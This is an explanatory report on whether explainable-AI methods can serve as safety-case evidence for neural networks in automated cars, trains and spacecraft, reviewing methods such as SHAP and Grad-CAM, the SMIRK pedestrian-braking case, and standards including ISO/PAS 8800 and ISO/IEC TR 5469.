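# Explainable AI as certification evidence in cars, trains and spacecraft

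## Safety cases and the main kinds of explanation

Explainable AI is research that tries to make a machine learning model's outputs or inner workings understandable to people. Its methods produce heat maps over an image, scores for each input, simplified copies of a model, or written reasons. Makers of cars, trains and spacecraft want to use neural networks, which learn their behaviour from example data, in functions where an error can kill someone or lose a mission. They must first convince an assessor, the independent person or body that judges such systems, that the system is acceptably safe, and they want to use explanations as evidence.

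In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, a neural network picks out the people in each camera image, and conventional software works out whether the car is about to hit one of them and applies the brakes. A driverless train poses much the same problem, with a far longer stopping distance. An assessor would want to know how often the network misses a person, whether the misses cluster in rain, at dusk or among children, how often the car brakes for nobody, and what the rest of the system does when the network is wrong. The assessor would also want to know what the network has learned. If most people in the training images stood at zebra crossings, the network may respond partly to the crossing, and it could then fail on a country road after passing every test in town. Tests can measure error rates, but it is harder to establish from tests alone what the network responds to. Explanation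 methods are mainly an attempt to find that out.

### Hazards and integrity levels

Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could cause harm and rate each one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) does this for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's radar finds objects ahead of the car, and a neural network checks the camera image to see whether the object is a pedestrian. The paper identifies two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake when nobody is there, which is somewhat less severe, but the driver cannot counteract it. Making the detector more sensitive reduces the first hazard but increases the second.

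These ratings determine the integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function. Carmakers combine severity, controllability and exposure (how often the dangerous situation occurs) into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Industry and rail use safety integrity levels SIL 1 to SIL 4. In *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues put the tolerable rate of dangerous failures for the most critical functions at around 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or one in roughly 114,000 years. They contrast this with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for an ordinary AI system. At ten images a second, a network that is right 99% of the time gets 360 images wrong every hour.

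The comparison is a little unfair, because an error on one image is not necessarily dangerous. If the network misses a person in one frame and finds her in the next, the car loses a tenth of a second. SMIRK's requirements allow for this. In 99% of sequences of five images, the network may miss a nearby pedestrian at most once. But an engineer cannot just multiply the error rates of successive frames, because glare that hides a person in one frame is probably still there in the next.

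Glare also shows the limits of the older idea of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly or failing safely. A network that misses a person against a low sun was never good enough for that situation, even though nothing in it has broken down. Carmakers treat such cases separately, as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and call the glare a triggering condition.

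### The V-model and the missing specification

For conventional software, much of the proof that a function meets its integrity level comes from how engineers developed it. Most standards lay the work out as a V. Engineers work down the left arm, turning the requirements for the whole system into more and more specific requirements for its parts, until a programmer can write code that meets them. They then work up the right arm, testing each part, then the parts together, then the whole system, each time against the requirements at the same level on the left. An assessor can trace any piece of code back to the hazard that made it necessary, or trace a hazard to the code that addresses it and the test for that code.

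Part of a pedestrian braking system fits this scheme. SMIRK's team could specify that the system must act when the radar indicates less than four seconds to collision, and a reviewer can check the code against that requirement. Nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, which is why the system uses a neural network. Training images take the place of the missing specification. The trained network consists of millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement, so a reviewer has nothing to read between the requirement to identify pedestrians and the test results.

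Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe the contrast as one between specification-driven and data-driven development. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, make a stronger claim about generative models, that developers discover many of their capabilities only after training. A pedestrian detector has a narrower job and will surprise its developers less, but they did not engineer it line by line either. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, but the grounds for trusting it on untested inputs are probabilistic.

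In some systems, engineers can avoid the problem by wrapping the network in a "safety bag", a conventional monitor that blocks unsafe outputs. The monitor carries the safety function, so the network itself need not meet the standard. This works when engineers can define an unsafe output, such as a speed above a limit. But to catch a missed pedestrian, the monitor would have to locate the pedestrian, which is the task assigned to the network.

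### Claim, argument and evidence

A developer presents its case to the assessor in a safety case (or assurance case). BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the network finds pedestrians within 80 metres". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a safety case is central to the rules for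 fully driverless vehicles that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026.

SMIRK's safety case is public, so readers can follow the whole argument. Its top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets the system's safety requirements for it on the rural roads the team designed it for. Supporting claims cover the requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. The case relies on 34 documents and data sets, which is a lot for one network with one task.

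The test results are the core of the evidence. The team required the network to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and make false detections in less than 0.1% of images. The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections, at 0.21%. The team had added an autoencoder as a filter. This second network compresses an image and rebuilds it. A large error in the rebuilt image suggests that the input is unlike the training data, and SMIRK then ignores the detection. With the filter, false detections fell to 0.015%, while misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the limit. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian at the first possible frame in all 25 simulated encounters and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres from the car.

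This evidence includes no explanation method, and Borg and colleagues write that SMIRK's models do not actively explain their outputs. A team can therefore write a complete safety case without one, at least for a simulator and a very restricted setting. In the tests, nearly all the false detections on images of children involved children more than 80 metres away, and the team attributed this to the few pixels available at that distance. That is plausible, but it is the engineers' inference, because the tests show only where the errors occur. The team might have checked it with an explanation method, but would then also have had to defend the claim that the explanation has fidelity, meaning that it accurately reflects what the network does.

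An argument about the network alone would also not be enough. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) stresses that safety arguments are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context. A 3.2% miss rate may be tolerable in a car with an attentive driver but unacceptable in a car without one.

### Certification and qualification

Cars and trains go through certification, in which someone confirms that they conform to regulations or standards. In Europe an authority approves a type of car before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Railway suppliers bring in an independent safety assessor and need an authority's permission to put a train into service.

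An uncrewed spacecraft usually faces no comparable approval of its on-board software. Instead, it goes through qualification, in which the builder uses tests, analysis, inspections and reviews to show the customer, often a space agency, that the design meets its requirements with some margin in the environment where it will operate. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that space standards are not based on IEC 61508, the general standard from which the car and rail standards descend. The difference affects what counts as good evidence. A car assessor has to consider harm to strangers across a large fleet, whereas the customer for a probe worries mostly about losing one craft that nobody can repair.

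### How the methods work

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output ("why did the network mark a person here?"), from global ones, which concern the model's logic as a whole. Safety claims are nearly always general, so anyone who offers local explanations as evidence has to argue from a sample. Most explanation methods for neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that engineers apply them to a trained model that is not itself understandable. The resulting explanations can match the model's outputs without matching the process that produced them.

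**Shapley values and SHAP.** A feature attribution gives each input a score for its share in the output. The best-known version borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let F be the set of inputs and v(S) the model's output when it has only the inputs in the subset S. The score of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

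The term in brackets is what input i adds when it joins the inputs already in S. The fraction weights each S so that the sum is the average of what i adds over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose input A is the image patch that contains the person and input B is the patch with the zebra crossing. The detector's confidence is 0 with neither, 0.6 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it comes after B, so its score is the average, 0.65. B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. The scores add up to 0.9, the full output. Together, the two patches raise the confidence by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits this surplus equally. An assessor might well be uneasy that over a quarter of the confidence comes from the crossing.

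*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that this is the only additive way of sharing out the output that satisfies three conditions. The scores must sum to the output (together with a base value, which is 0 in the example), an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if its contribution rises. The paper calls the resulting method SHAP. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP takes v(S) to be the average output over plausible values for the missing inputs. For convenience it often treats the inputs as independent of each other, although neighbouring patches of a road scene are not. The number of subsets also doubles with each input, to over a million for 20 patches, so in practice SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

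A **saliency map** is a feature attribution for images, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced one of the most widely used saliency techniques. It works on convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a coarse grid that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the network's score for a class such as "pedestrian" with respect to each grid, which measures how much the score would change if the grid's values changed slightly. It averages the gradient over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

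The method is fast because it takes only one forward pass and part of one backward pass. It is also coarse. A child 80 metres away occupies a few pixels, and one cell of the grid may cover both the child and the hedge beside her. In the method's user studies, untrained people could use the maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even where both made identical predictions. That is encouraging for debugging, but picking the better of two networks is much easier than judging whether one is safe. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, add that a saliency map shows which inputs mattered but not how the model used them. A bright patch over the legs is consistent with the model inferring a person from legs, but also with several worse rules.

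**Counterfactual explanation** methods search for a small change to the input that would have changed the output, and return the altered input. For the pedestrian detector, this might be the same scene with the pedestrian in a darker coat, where the detector no longer finds the pedestrian. This comes closer to showing how the model uses an input, because it locates a point on the boundary between two decisions. However, the smallest change that flips a neural network's output is often a faint pattern of noise that no camera would record. Useful methods therefore search only realistic images, so the explanation depends partly on what the developer counts as realistic.

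**Surrogate models.** Another approach is to train a simple, readable model to imitate the complex one. A global surrogate might be a decision tree trained on thousands of the network's outputs. A local surrogate imitates the network only around one input. LIME, a common local method, blanks out regions of an image in many combinations, records the outputs and fits a weighted linear formula to them. This gives each region a score, as SHAP does, but Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual weighting does not recover the Shapley values, so the scores need not sum to the output. The surrogate is easy to read, but the car runs the original network. If a tree agrees with the network on 98% of scenes, the other 2% may well include the rare scenes that worry an assessor. Sheh and Monteath point out that, in general, only further probing can find where the two models disagree.

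**Concept-based and inherently readable models.** Engineers can avoid imitation by building a model that people can read. A list of rules or a short decision tree is its own explanation. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cite work that formally verifies models made of decision trees. Such models are generally too weak for raw camera images, and a tree with ten thousand branches is no longer readable. Concept-based methods are a compromise. One makes the network first predict features that people have names for (head, legs, wheel) and then decide from those alone, so the explanation is a list of concepts with their values. Another leaves the network unchanged, looks for a direction in its internal activations that corresponds to a concept, and measures how far the output changes along it. In both cases someone has to choose the concepts, and the network may encode other information in them.

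**Structural causal models.** A structural causal model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for each effect. It can cover the whole situation, including the weather, the lens, the network and the brakes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, distinguished three levels of question that show why such a model is useful. Association questions are about what occurs together, such as how often the detector misses people in foggy images. Intervention questions are about the effect of a change, such as how often the detector would miss people if we added fog to a set of scenes. The two answers can differ because fog is common at dawn, when the light is also poor. Counterfactual questions are about a single past event, such as whether the detector would have found a particular person had there been no fog. Data about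 one level generally cannot settle a question at a higher level without causal assumptions.

An example with invented numbers shows how the highest level works. Suppose fog density F runs from 0 to 1, image contrast is C = 0.9 − 0.6F + U, where U stands for everything else, and the detector needs a contrast of at least 0.5. In an accident, the recorded fog was 0.5 and the contrast 0.15. Fog alone would have left a contrast of 0.6, so U must have been −0.45, perhaps because of a dirty lens. If the fog is set to zero and U stays the same, the contrast rises only to 0.45 and the detector still misses the person. Fog does cause misses in this model, but removing it would not have prevented this one. A counterfactual explanation in the earlier sense is different because it is produced by editing the network's input and running the network again, with no account of what in the world would cause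 the edit. The causal model's weakness is that people have to draw the graph and defend the equations.

**Reasoning traces.** Some recent driving models include a language model and produce a reasoning trace along with the steering and braking, which is text saying, for example, that the car is slowing because a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. A trace is the easiest of these kinds of explanation to read, and it can mention things that a heat map cannot, such as a right of way or an expected movement. It may not be a direct report of the decision, because nothing guarantees that the explanation results from the same operation that generated the decision, even though both come from the same network. Sheh and Monteath give this caution about networks trained to explain themselves.

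### Four uses of an explanation

Which of these explanations is good enough depends on how people use it. In development, engineers use explanations to find faults. If a heat map highlights the zebra crossing, they may suspect that the model relies on the crossing to detect people, and they can test this by photographing people elsewhere. The map can mislead them fairly often and still be useful, because they rely on the test to confirm the fault.

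If a heat map is itself the evidence that the network responds to people, an error in the map becomes an error in the safety case. An assessor therefore needs to know how faithful the method is and how the developer chose the examples. A few selected examples are weak evidence for a claim about every road in the operating area. Sheh and Monteath hold that compliance calls for explanations drawn from the decision process itself, and that developers should be extremely cautious about using techniques that cannot supply them. Read strictly, this would rule out most existing explanation methods for neural networks. A milder reading is that a post-hoc explanation can support a claim alongside tests but should not be the only evidence for it.

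Warnings in operation are part of runtime supervision, the checks that run beside a model and flag outputs that should not be trusted. SMIRK has to process ten images a second, so it has no time for a SHAP estimate that needs thousands of runs of the network. The output usually goes to other software, so a single number may be more useful than a picture. SMIRK's autoencoder produces such a number, but it could not reliably tell pedestrians from plain cylinders at close range, so the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

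Accident investigators have weeks instead of milliseconds, and they need to explain only one event. They often ask the counterfactual question about the fog and the lens. To answer it, they need the images, the outputs and the exact version of the network from that moment, and no explanation method can make up for a missing record. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN rules require driverless vehicles to carry a storage system for safety-relevant data.

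## What standards and law ask of an explanation

An assessor judges a safety case largely against published standards, so a developer who offers an explanation as evidence has to show which requirement it helps to meet. Few requirements mention explanations. Anyone who claims to conform to a standard must meet its requirements, but an annex marked "informative" contains only background and advice. Standards are voluntary, although a law, a customer or an approval authority can make one compulsory in practice.

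### AI classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The most detailed treatment across industries is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The Bureau of Indian Standards has made the full text publicly available in an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). ISO and IEC wrote the report because mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can claim to conform to it, but developers and assessors can use its scheme to work out how much of the usual evidence an AI component can supply.

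The scheme sorts components into three classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component, such as a simple linear formula with coefficients chosen by an engineer, under existing functional safety standards, as they would ordinary software. For Class II components, existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest and reduce the risk enough. For Class III components, no such methods are known yet. One system can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

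A separate scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does in the system. The examples below are illustrative and use a car with pedestrian braking.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make automated decisions | A network finds pedestrians and the car brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty lens |
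| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool generates the braking logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner avoids busy crossings, so the car needs emergency braking less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A voice assistant runs in a separate partition |

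Under TR 5469, existing standards are enough for a component of any class at level D. At every other level, the developer of a Class II component has to assemble an "appropriate set of requirements", and TR 5469 offers no approach for a Class III component.

An explanation tool could also fall under this scheme. A surrogate model that engineers consult only during development would presumably be classed as B2. If the car used the same surrogate to reject doubtful detections, the class would rise to A1 or A2, and the developer would need to show that the surrogate was safe as well.

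### From desirable properties to acceptance criteria

For Class II components, TR 5469 provides a procedure called the three-stage realization principle for finding the requirements. It divides an AI system into data acquisition, knowledge induction (mainly training) and processing, in which the trained model generates outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, breaks them down into topics, finds methods that address those topics and derives acceptance criteria from the methods. The developer then uses the criteria in an overall argument, for example a safety case, which has to agree with the general rules on tolerable risk.

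An annex applies this to a car with two layers of control. A mission layer plans and drives, and a protection layer identifies dangerous conditions and brakes. The component under study is a camera network at level A1. The annex gives it seven properties, including interpretability, which it presents as the question of how to get insight into the design. It works through only specifiability, with concrete advice such as having two people label each image independently and a third relabel a random 10% of the images. A developer could adopt that rule and an assessor could check it. The annex gives no topics, methods or thresholds for interpretability.

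A second example concerns a warehouse robot that stops when its cameras detect an obstacle too close. Interpretability here means that people can understand the network's results and that the results match what the safety requirements lead them to expect. This definition concerns the network's outputs, whereas the car example concerned its inner workings. The robot's list of properties also includes transparency, but the table that assigns properties to stages lists explainability instead, which may be an editing slip. Still, a developer who had to demonstrate interpretability to an assessor would not learn from these examples what to demonstrate.

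### Transparency and explainability

Clause 8.3 of TR 5469 defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way that people can understand. It defines a system as transparent if the relevant people can obtain appropriate information about its internal processes. A supplier who handed over every weight of a pedestrian detector would make it highly transparent but hardly explainable. A list of the image regions that most influenced a detection could be an explanation even if the supplier kept the weights secret.

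Nothing in the definition of explainability refers to fidelity. The clause deals with that separately, in a warning that a system can provide clear and coherent information about its decisions that is inaccurate or incomplete. It then gives four points to consider:

- whether enough information about the system is available
- whether the intended recipient can understand it
- whether it is consistently correct, complete and reproducible
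- whether it is adequate for the confidence required

These four points are the closest TR 5469 comes to a test of a good explanation. They are sensible, but an assessor would struggle to apply them. SHAP estimates based on random samples can differ slightly between two runs on the same image, and nobody has set a limit on how much they can differ and still count as reproducible. Completeness is even harder to apply, because a later clause on saliency maps describes explanations of black-box models as always incomplete. Taken literally, the two passages would exclude every post-hoc explanation of a neural network. A more workable reading is that the developer should state what an explanation leaves out and argue that the omission does not affect the claim.

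An explanation may be intended for someone other than an assessor. TR 5469 mentions developers, first responders and bystanders, and gives an example in which the lack of an explanation creates a hazard. An automated car slows down because of black ice. The driver, who has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car has slowed and takes over. A short message on the dashboard might prevent an accident, but it would be of little use to an assessor, who needs to know how the car behaves on icy roads in general.

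According to the clause, high explainability also protects against unpredictable behaviour but sometimes lowers the quality of the decisions. In a pedestrian detector, this could mean choosing between a readable model and one that misses fewer people, and it is not clear that the readable model would be safer. Where full explainability is out of reach, the clause recommends a methodical, documented evaluation of how interpretable the model is, with attention to the consequences of a wrong decision. This evaluation helps engineers compare candidate models and helps investigators after a failure, provided the system recorded its input data.

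### Why evidence from the process comes first

Clause 9.3.1 of TR 5469 describes two routes to verifying a trained model, one of which is to analyse the model and extract an account of its behaviour that people can understand. In theory, if people could explain the behaviour completely, they could treat the system as Class I, because a reviewer could check the learned rules much as they would check code. Clause 9.6 adds a variant in which a person extracts the knowledge from the model and writes it as conventional software.

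That variant also shows an oddity in the Class I route. Developers turn to a network because they lack a specification, but a complete explanation would be that specification, leaving much less reason to keep the network. The route is more plausible for small models, though according to clause 8.3 even decision trees quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

The other route is indirect. The assessor examines how the developer built the model, and above all the data. TR 5469 poses four questions:

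- Is there data for every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis?
- Does the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations behind each risk?
- Is there enough of it, and is it diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable under changes that a person would regard as unimportant?

Explanation methods are one of many suggestions under the question about stability. A separate annex suggests using them to check whether the data is complete.

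TR 5469 favours the indirect route. Clause 9.2.4 calls explainable AI a "future solution" and notes that solutions based on the development process are more often available. Clause 9.6 describes it as impractical, for now, to require a sufficient explanation for every Class II system. According to the clause, partial views of a model's internals, such as heat maps of the nodes that contributed to a decision, can still help in verification and audits, especially when the system decides differently from what its developers intended. The developer then has to check whether the explanation is consistent with the safety requirements. But an explanation taken from the middle layers of a network cannot justify safe behaviour on its own, because unexplained processing in the other layers may invalidate it. The same objection applies to Grad-CAM, which takes its map from a single layer.

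This preference rests on what is available. Good records of the process can show that the developer gave the network the right data, but not what the network learned from it. Suppose a developer adds images of people in wheelchairs because the hazard analysis identified a risk to them. TR 5469 itself points out that the effect of such additions on the trained model is uncertain, that engineers cannot test each one separately, and that new data may disturb what the network learned about other risks. Even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that the model learns the intended behaviour.

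ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements. Part 1 will set requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use with the relevant industry's functional safety standard, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will offer guidance on the same subjects, according to the ISO/IEC proposal. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A developer should therefore treat the classes and usage levels of TR 5469 as subject to revision.

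TR 5469 also refers readers to TS 6254, a specification on explainability that ISO/IEC (2025) has since published. TS 6254 sets out what developers, auditors, authorities and others want from an explanation, and describes properties for comparing explanation methods. It could help a developer define who an explanation is for and what purpose it serves, but it covers AI systems in general and is not specific to safety functions.

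### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262, one of the two established standards that carmakers mainly use, covers functional safety. It requires a hazard analysis, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) for each hazard, and development along the V-model with the rigour that the ASIL requires. It applies directly to the processor and the conventional software around a neural network. It may be sufficient by itself for a few simple AI techniques, which correspond to Class I. It doesn't require an explanation of a trained model, because it was written for systems that engineers specify.

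ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), so it applies when a neural network misses a pedestrian even though nothing has broken. Developers must identify the system's functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in its design, and the triggering conditions that expose them. They must then evaluate the risk, reduce it where necessary, and show that the risk from scenarios they have not thought of is also acceptably low.

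Explanations can help with that last task. Suppose engineers draw heat maps for 200 missed pedestrians and find that many highlight reflections on wet asphalt. This gives them a candidate triggering condition that may not have been on their list, and they can test it with the same scenes on dry and wet roads. The standard allows engineers to find the condition in other ways. Safety standards describe required outcomes without prescribing the methods, as Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) observe in *Output Type Before Quality*.

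### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It also applies to an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover because it concerns only functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings.

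According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI applications differ so much, and the technology changes so fast, that ISO could not set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on how to build an "assurance argument" for each project, which is in effect the part of the safety case that deals with AI. Developers have considerable freedom in choosing their evidence, but they have to justify more as a result.

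The document's treatment of causes is the most important part for explanations. Clause 6.7.1 defines a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which produces an AI error that can spread through the system. In the pedestrian example, the triggering condition might be a low sun, and the insufficiency might be a network trained on too few backlit images. The error would be failing to detect the person, and the car would then fail to brake. Priyadershi and colleagues report that clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies the errors, faults and insufficiencies in such chains. They add that the possible techniques listed in the document include counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks, which are graphs of causes with probabilities attached.

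How much this demands depends on what "cause" means. Priyadershi and colleagues take it in the sense of Pearl's intervention questions, so a developer has to establish what would happen if someone changed the light. They acknowledge that this is an interpretive choice and that other readings would favour no particular kind of method. Their rubric of 19 criteria for explanation methods depends partly on this reading. It has some support, because causal Bayesian networks are on the list, but the listed techniques are optional.

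There is a good case for a looser reading, because safety engineers have long traced causes with fault trees, diagrams in which experts work back from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it. Many assessors might accept a well-argued fault tree for misses in low sun, supported by tests. Even the stricter reading does not always require an explanation of the network. If engineers render the same scenes under different light and count the misses, they have intervened and measured the effect, so they would know that low sun causes misses without knowing what happens inside the network. They would need more than this to find the insufficiency through which low sun leads to a miss, and an explanation method might help.

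Explainability itself has a much weaker position. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 lists it as a safety-related property, but the annex is informative and takes up about two of the document's more than 160 pages. Another informative annex in ISO's August 2024 draft has short entries, under measures for training, on saliency maps and on interpretable latent features, which are internal quantities that people can make sense of. ISO describes the safety-related properties as something developers can use to build a convincing claim. A developer can ignore explainability and still conform, although an assessor may well ask why.

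These arrangements are provisional, because ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026 and plans to turn it into a series of full international standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts are to cover specific methods such as machine learning. ISO received the proposal for Part 2 on 3 March 2026 and has since registered it as a new project. Work on a companion report, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. That report would be a natural place to set a threshold for the quality of an explanation, if anyone sets one.

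### AMLAS: a procedure for the safety case

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), free guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives developers a step-by-step way to write the argument about a machine learning component. Neither TR 5469 nor the car standards provide this. Each of the six stages in AMLAS has set activities, documents to produce and a template for the corresponding part of the safety case. SMIRK's team used AMLAS to write the system's safety case.

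1. **Scoping.** The developer describes the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the machine learning component has to meet. No trained model exists yet, so there is nothing to explain, although explanations of an earlier model may point to likely hazards.
2. **Safety requirements.** The developer translates these into requirements on performance and robustness, such as SMIRK's limits on missed pedestrians and false detections. A requirement that detections must depend on the person and not on the crossing would belong here, and it would create a need for explanations later.
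3. **Data management.** The developer shows that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Heat maps from a trial model could reveal that too many of the people in the images are standing at crossings.
4. **Model learning.** The developer chooses a type of model, trains it and records the reasons for each choice. A readable model is one option, and explanations can help with finding faults in any other.
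5. **Verification.** Using data that the training team has not seen, the developer shows that the model meets its requirements. An explanation offered here becomes evidence, so its fidelity matters most at this stage.
6. **Deployment.** The developer integrates the model into the system and checks that the earlier assumptions hold in operation. Runtime supervision and records for investigators belong here.

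Priyadershi and colleagues divide the last stage in two, because monitoring requires a signal in real time, while an investigator needs to locate a fault afterwards. The division is useful, since few methods can do both. Explanations could be used at all six stages, though SMIRK's team used none.

### European and United Nations law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This transparency duty mostly does not apply directly to cars and trains. Article 2 and Annex I put vehicles and railways in a group of products that already have their own approval laws, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in that group.

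The duty can still apply through the vehicle and rail laws. The Act amends these laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new rules under them on AI safety components. The date for a pedestrian detector or a driverless train therefore depends on when the Commission adopts such rules, not on the Act's general deadlines for high-risk systems. What explanation will be required depends on how the Commission adapts a duty written for users of AI to an approval procedure run by engineers. Meanwhile, railway companies follow their own safety standards.

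The United Nations rules of June 2026 require a safety case for driverless vehicles. An explanation of the model would fit naturally there, but the safety case requirement does not itself make one mandatory. The data that each vehicle has to store may contribute more to explanations in the long run, since investigators depend on it.

The UN's vehicle regulators are also drafting a separate reference document on AI. UNECE's *Proposal to refresh the working draft reference document* (2026), from July, would specify which uses of AI in regulated safety systems the document covers and reorganise its main discussion around ideas that recur in international standards. The regulators were therefore still settling the scope of their AI guidance a month after the driving rules were adopted.

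### What is required, recommended or only mentioned

| Item | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, and development to the resulting ASIL | ISO 26262 | Required |
| Identification of insufficiencies and triggering conditions | ISO 21448 | Required |
| Safety analysis that identifies AI errors, faults and insufficiencies | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 13.3 | Required |
| Safety case for the vehicle | UN rules on driverless vehicles | Required |
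| Storage of safety-relevant data | UN rules on driverless vehicles | Required |
| Transparency of high-risk AI to its users | EU AI Act | Required in general; for cars and trains, only through later rules |
| Documented evaluation of a model's interpretability | TR 5469, clause 8.3 | Recommended |
| Causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis | ISO/PAS 8800 | Listed as possible techniques |
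| Explainability as a safety-related property | ISO/PAS 8800, Annex D | Mentioned in an informative annex |
| Saliency maps | TR 5469; ISO's August 2024 draft | Mentioned as an aid to development |

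## A rubric for choosing explanation methods in automated driving

The standards largely leave the choice of evidence to the developer, so a team that wants to offer an explanation must decide which method suits each requirement. Priyadershi and colleagues propose checking, before judging a method's quality, whether its type of output could in principle supply the evidence a requirement calls for. They call this structural admissibility. For example, even an accurate ranked list of inputs cannot show how fog leads to a collision, because it leaves out the steps between them. Admissibility is necessary for good evidence but not sufficient, since an admissible method can still give a wrong answer.

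Their rubric, which the SAFECOMP safety conference accepted for its 2026 workshops, applies this test to six explanation methods and 19 criteria. They conclude that at three stages of the safety lifecycle, only causal methods can supply what the standards require.

### From clauses to criteria

The team searched AMLAS, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for clauses that explicitly or implicitly require explanatory evidence. They assigned each clause to one of seven lifecycle stages and reworded it as a testable criterion for an explanation method's output.

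Criterion H1, for example, is based on the chain from triggering condition to AI error in clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800, which the required safety analysis has to cover. If the triggering condition is low sun, the evidence has to show the steps by which it leads to missed pedestrians, not only that the two tend to occur together. H1 therefore requires that the "output contains a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour".

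A method satisfies a criterion if its type of output always contains the content the criterion requires. It partly satisfies the criterion if the output implies that content without guaranteeing it, and fails if the output cannot represent it. A structural causal model satisfies H1 because its graph has arrows from causes to effects. A counterfactual explanation partly satisfies H1 because it shows a single path from a changed input to a changed output. SHAP fails H1 because its scores have no arrows between them.

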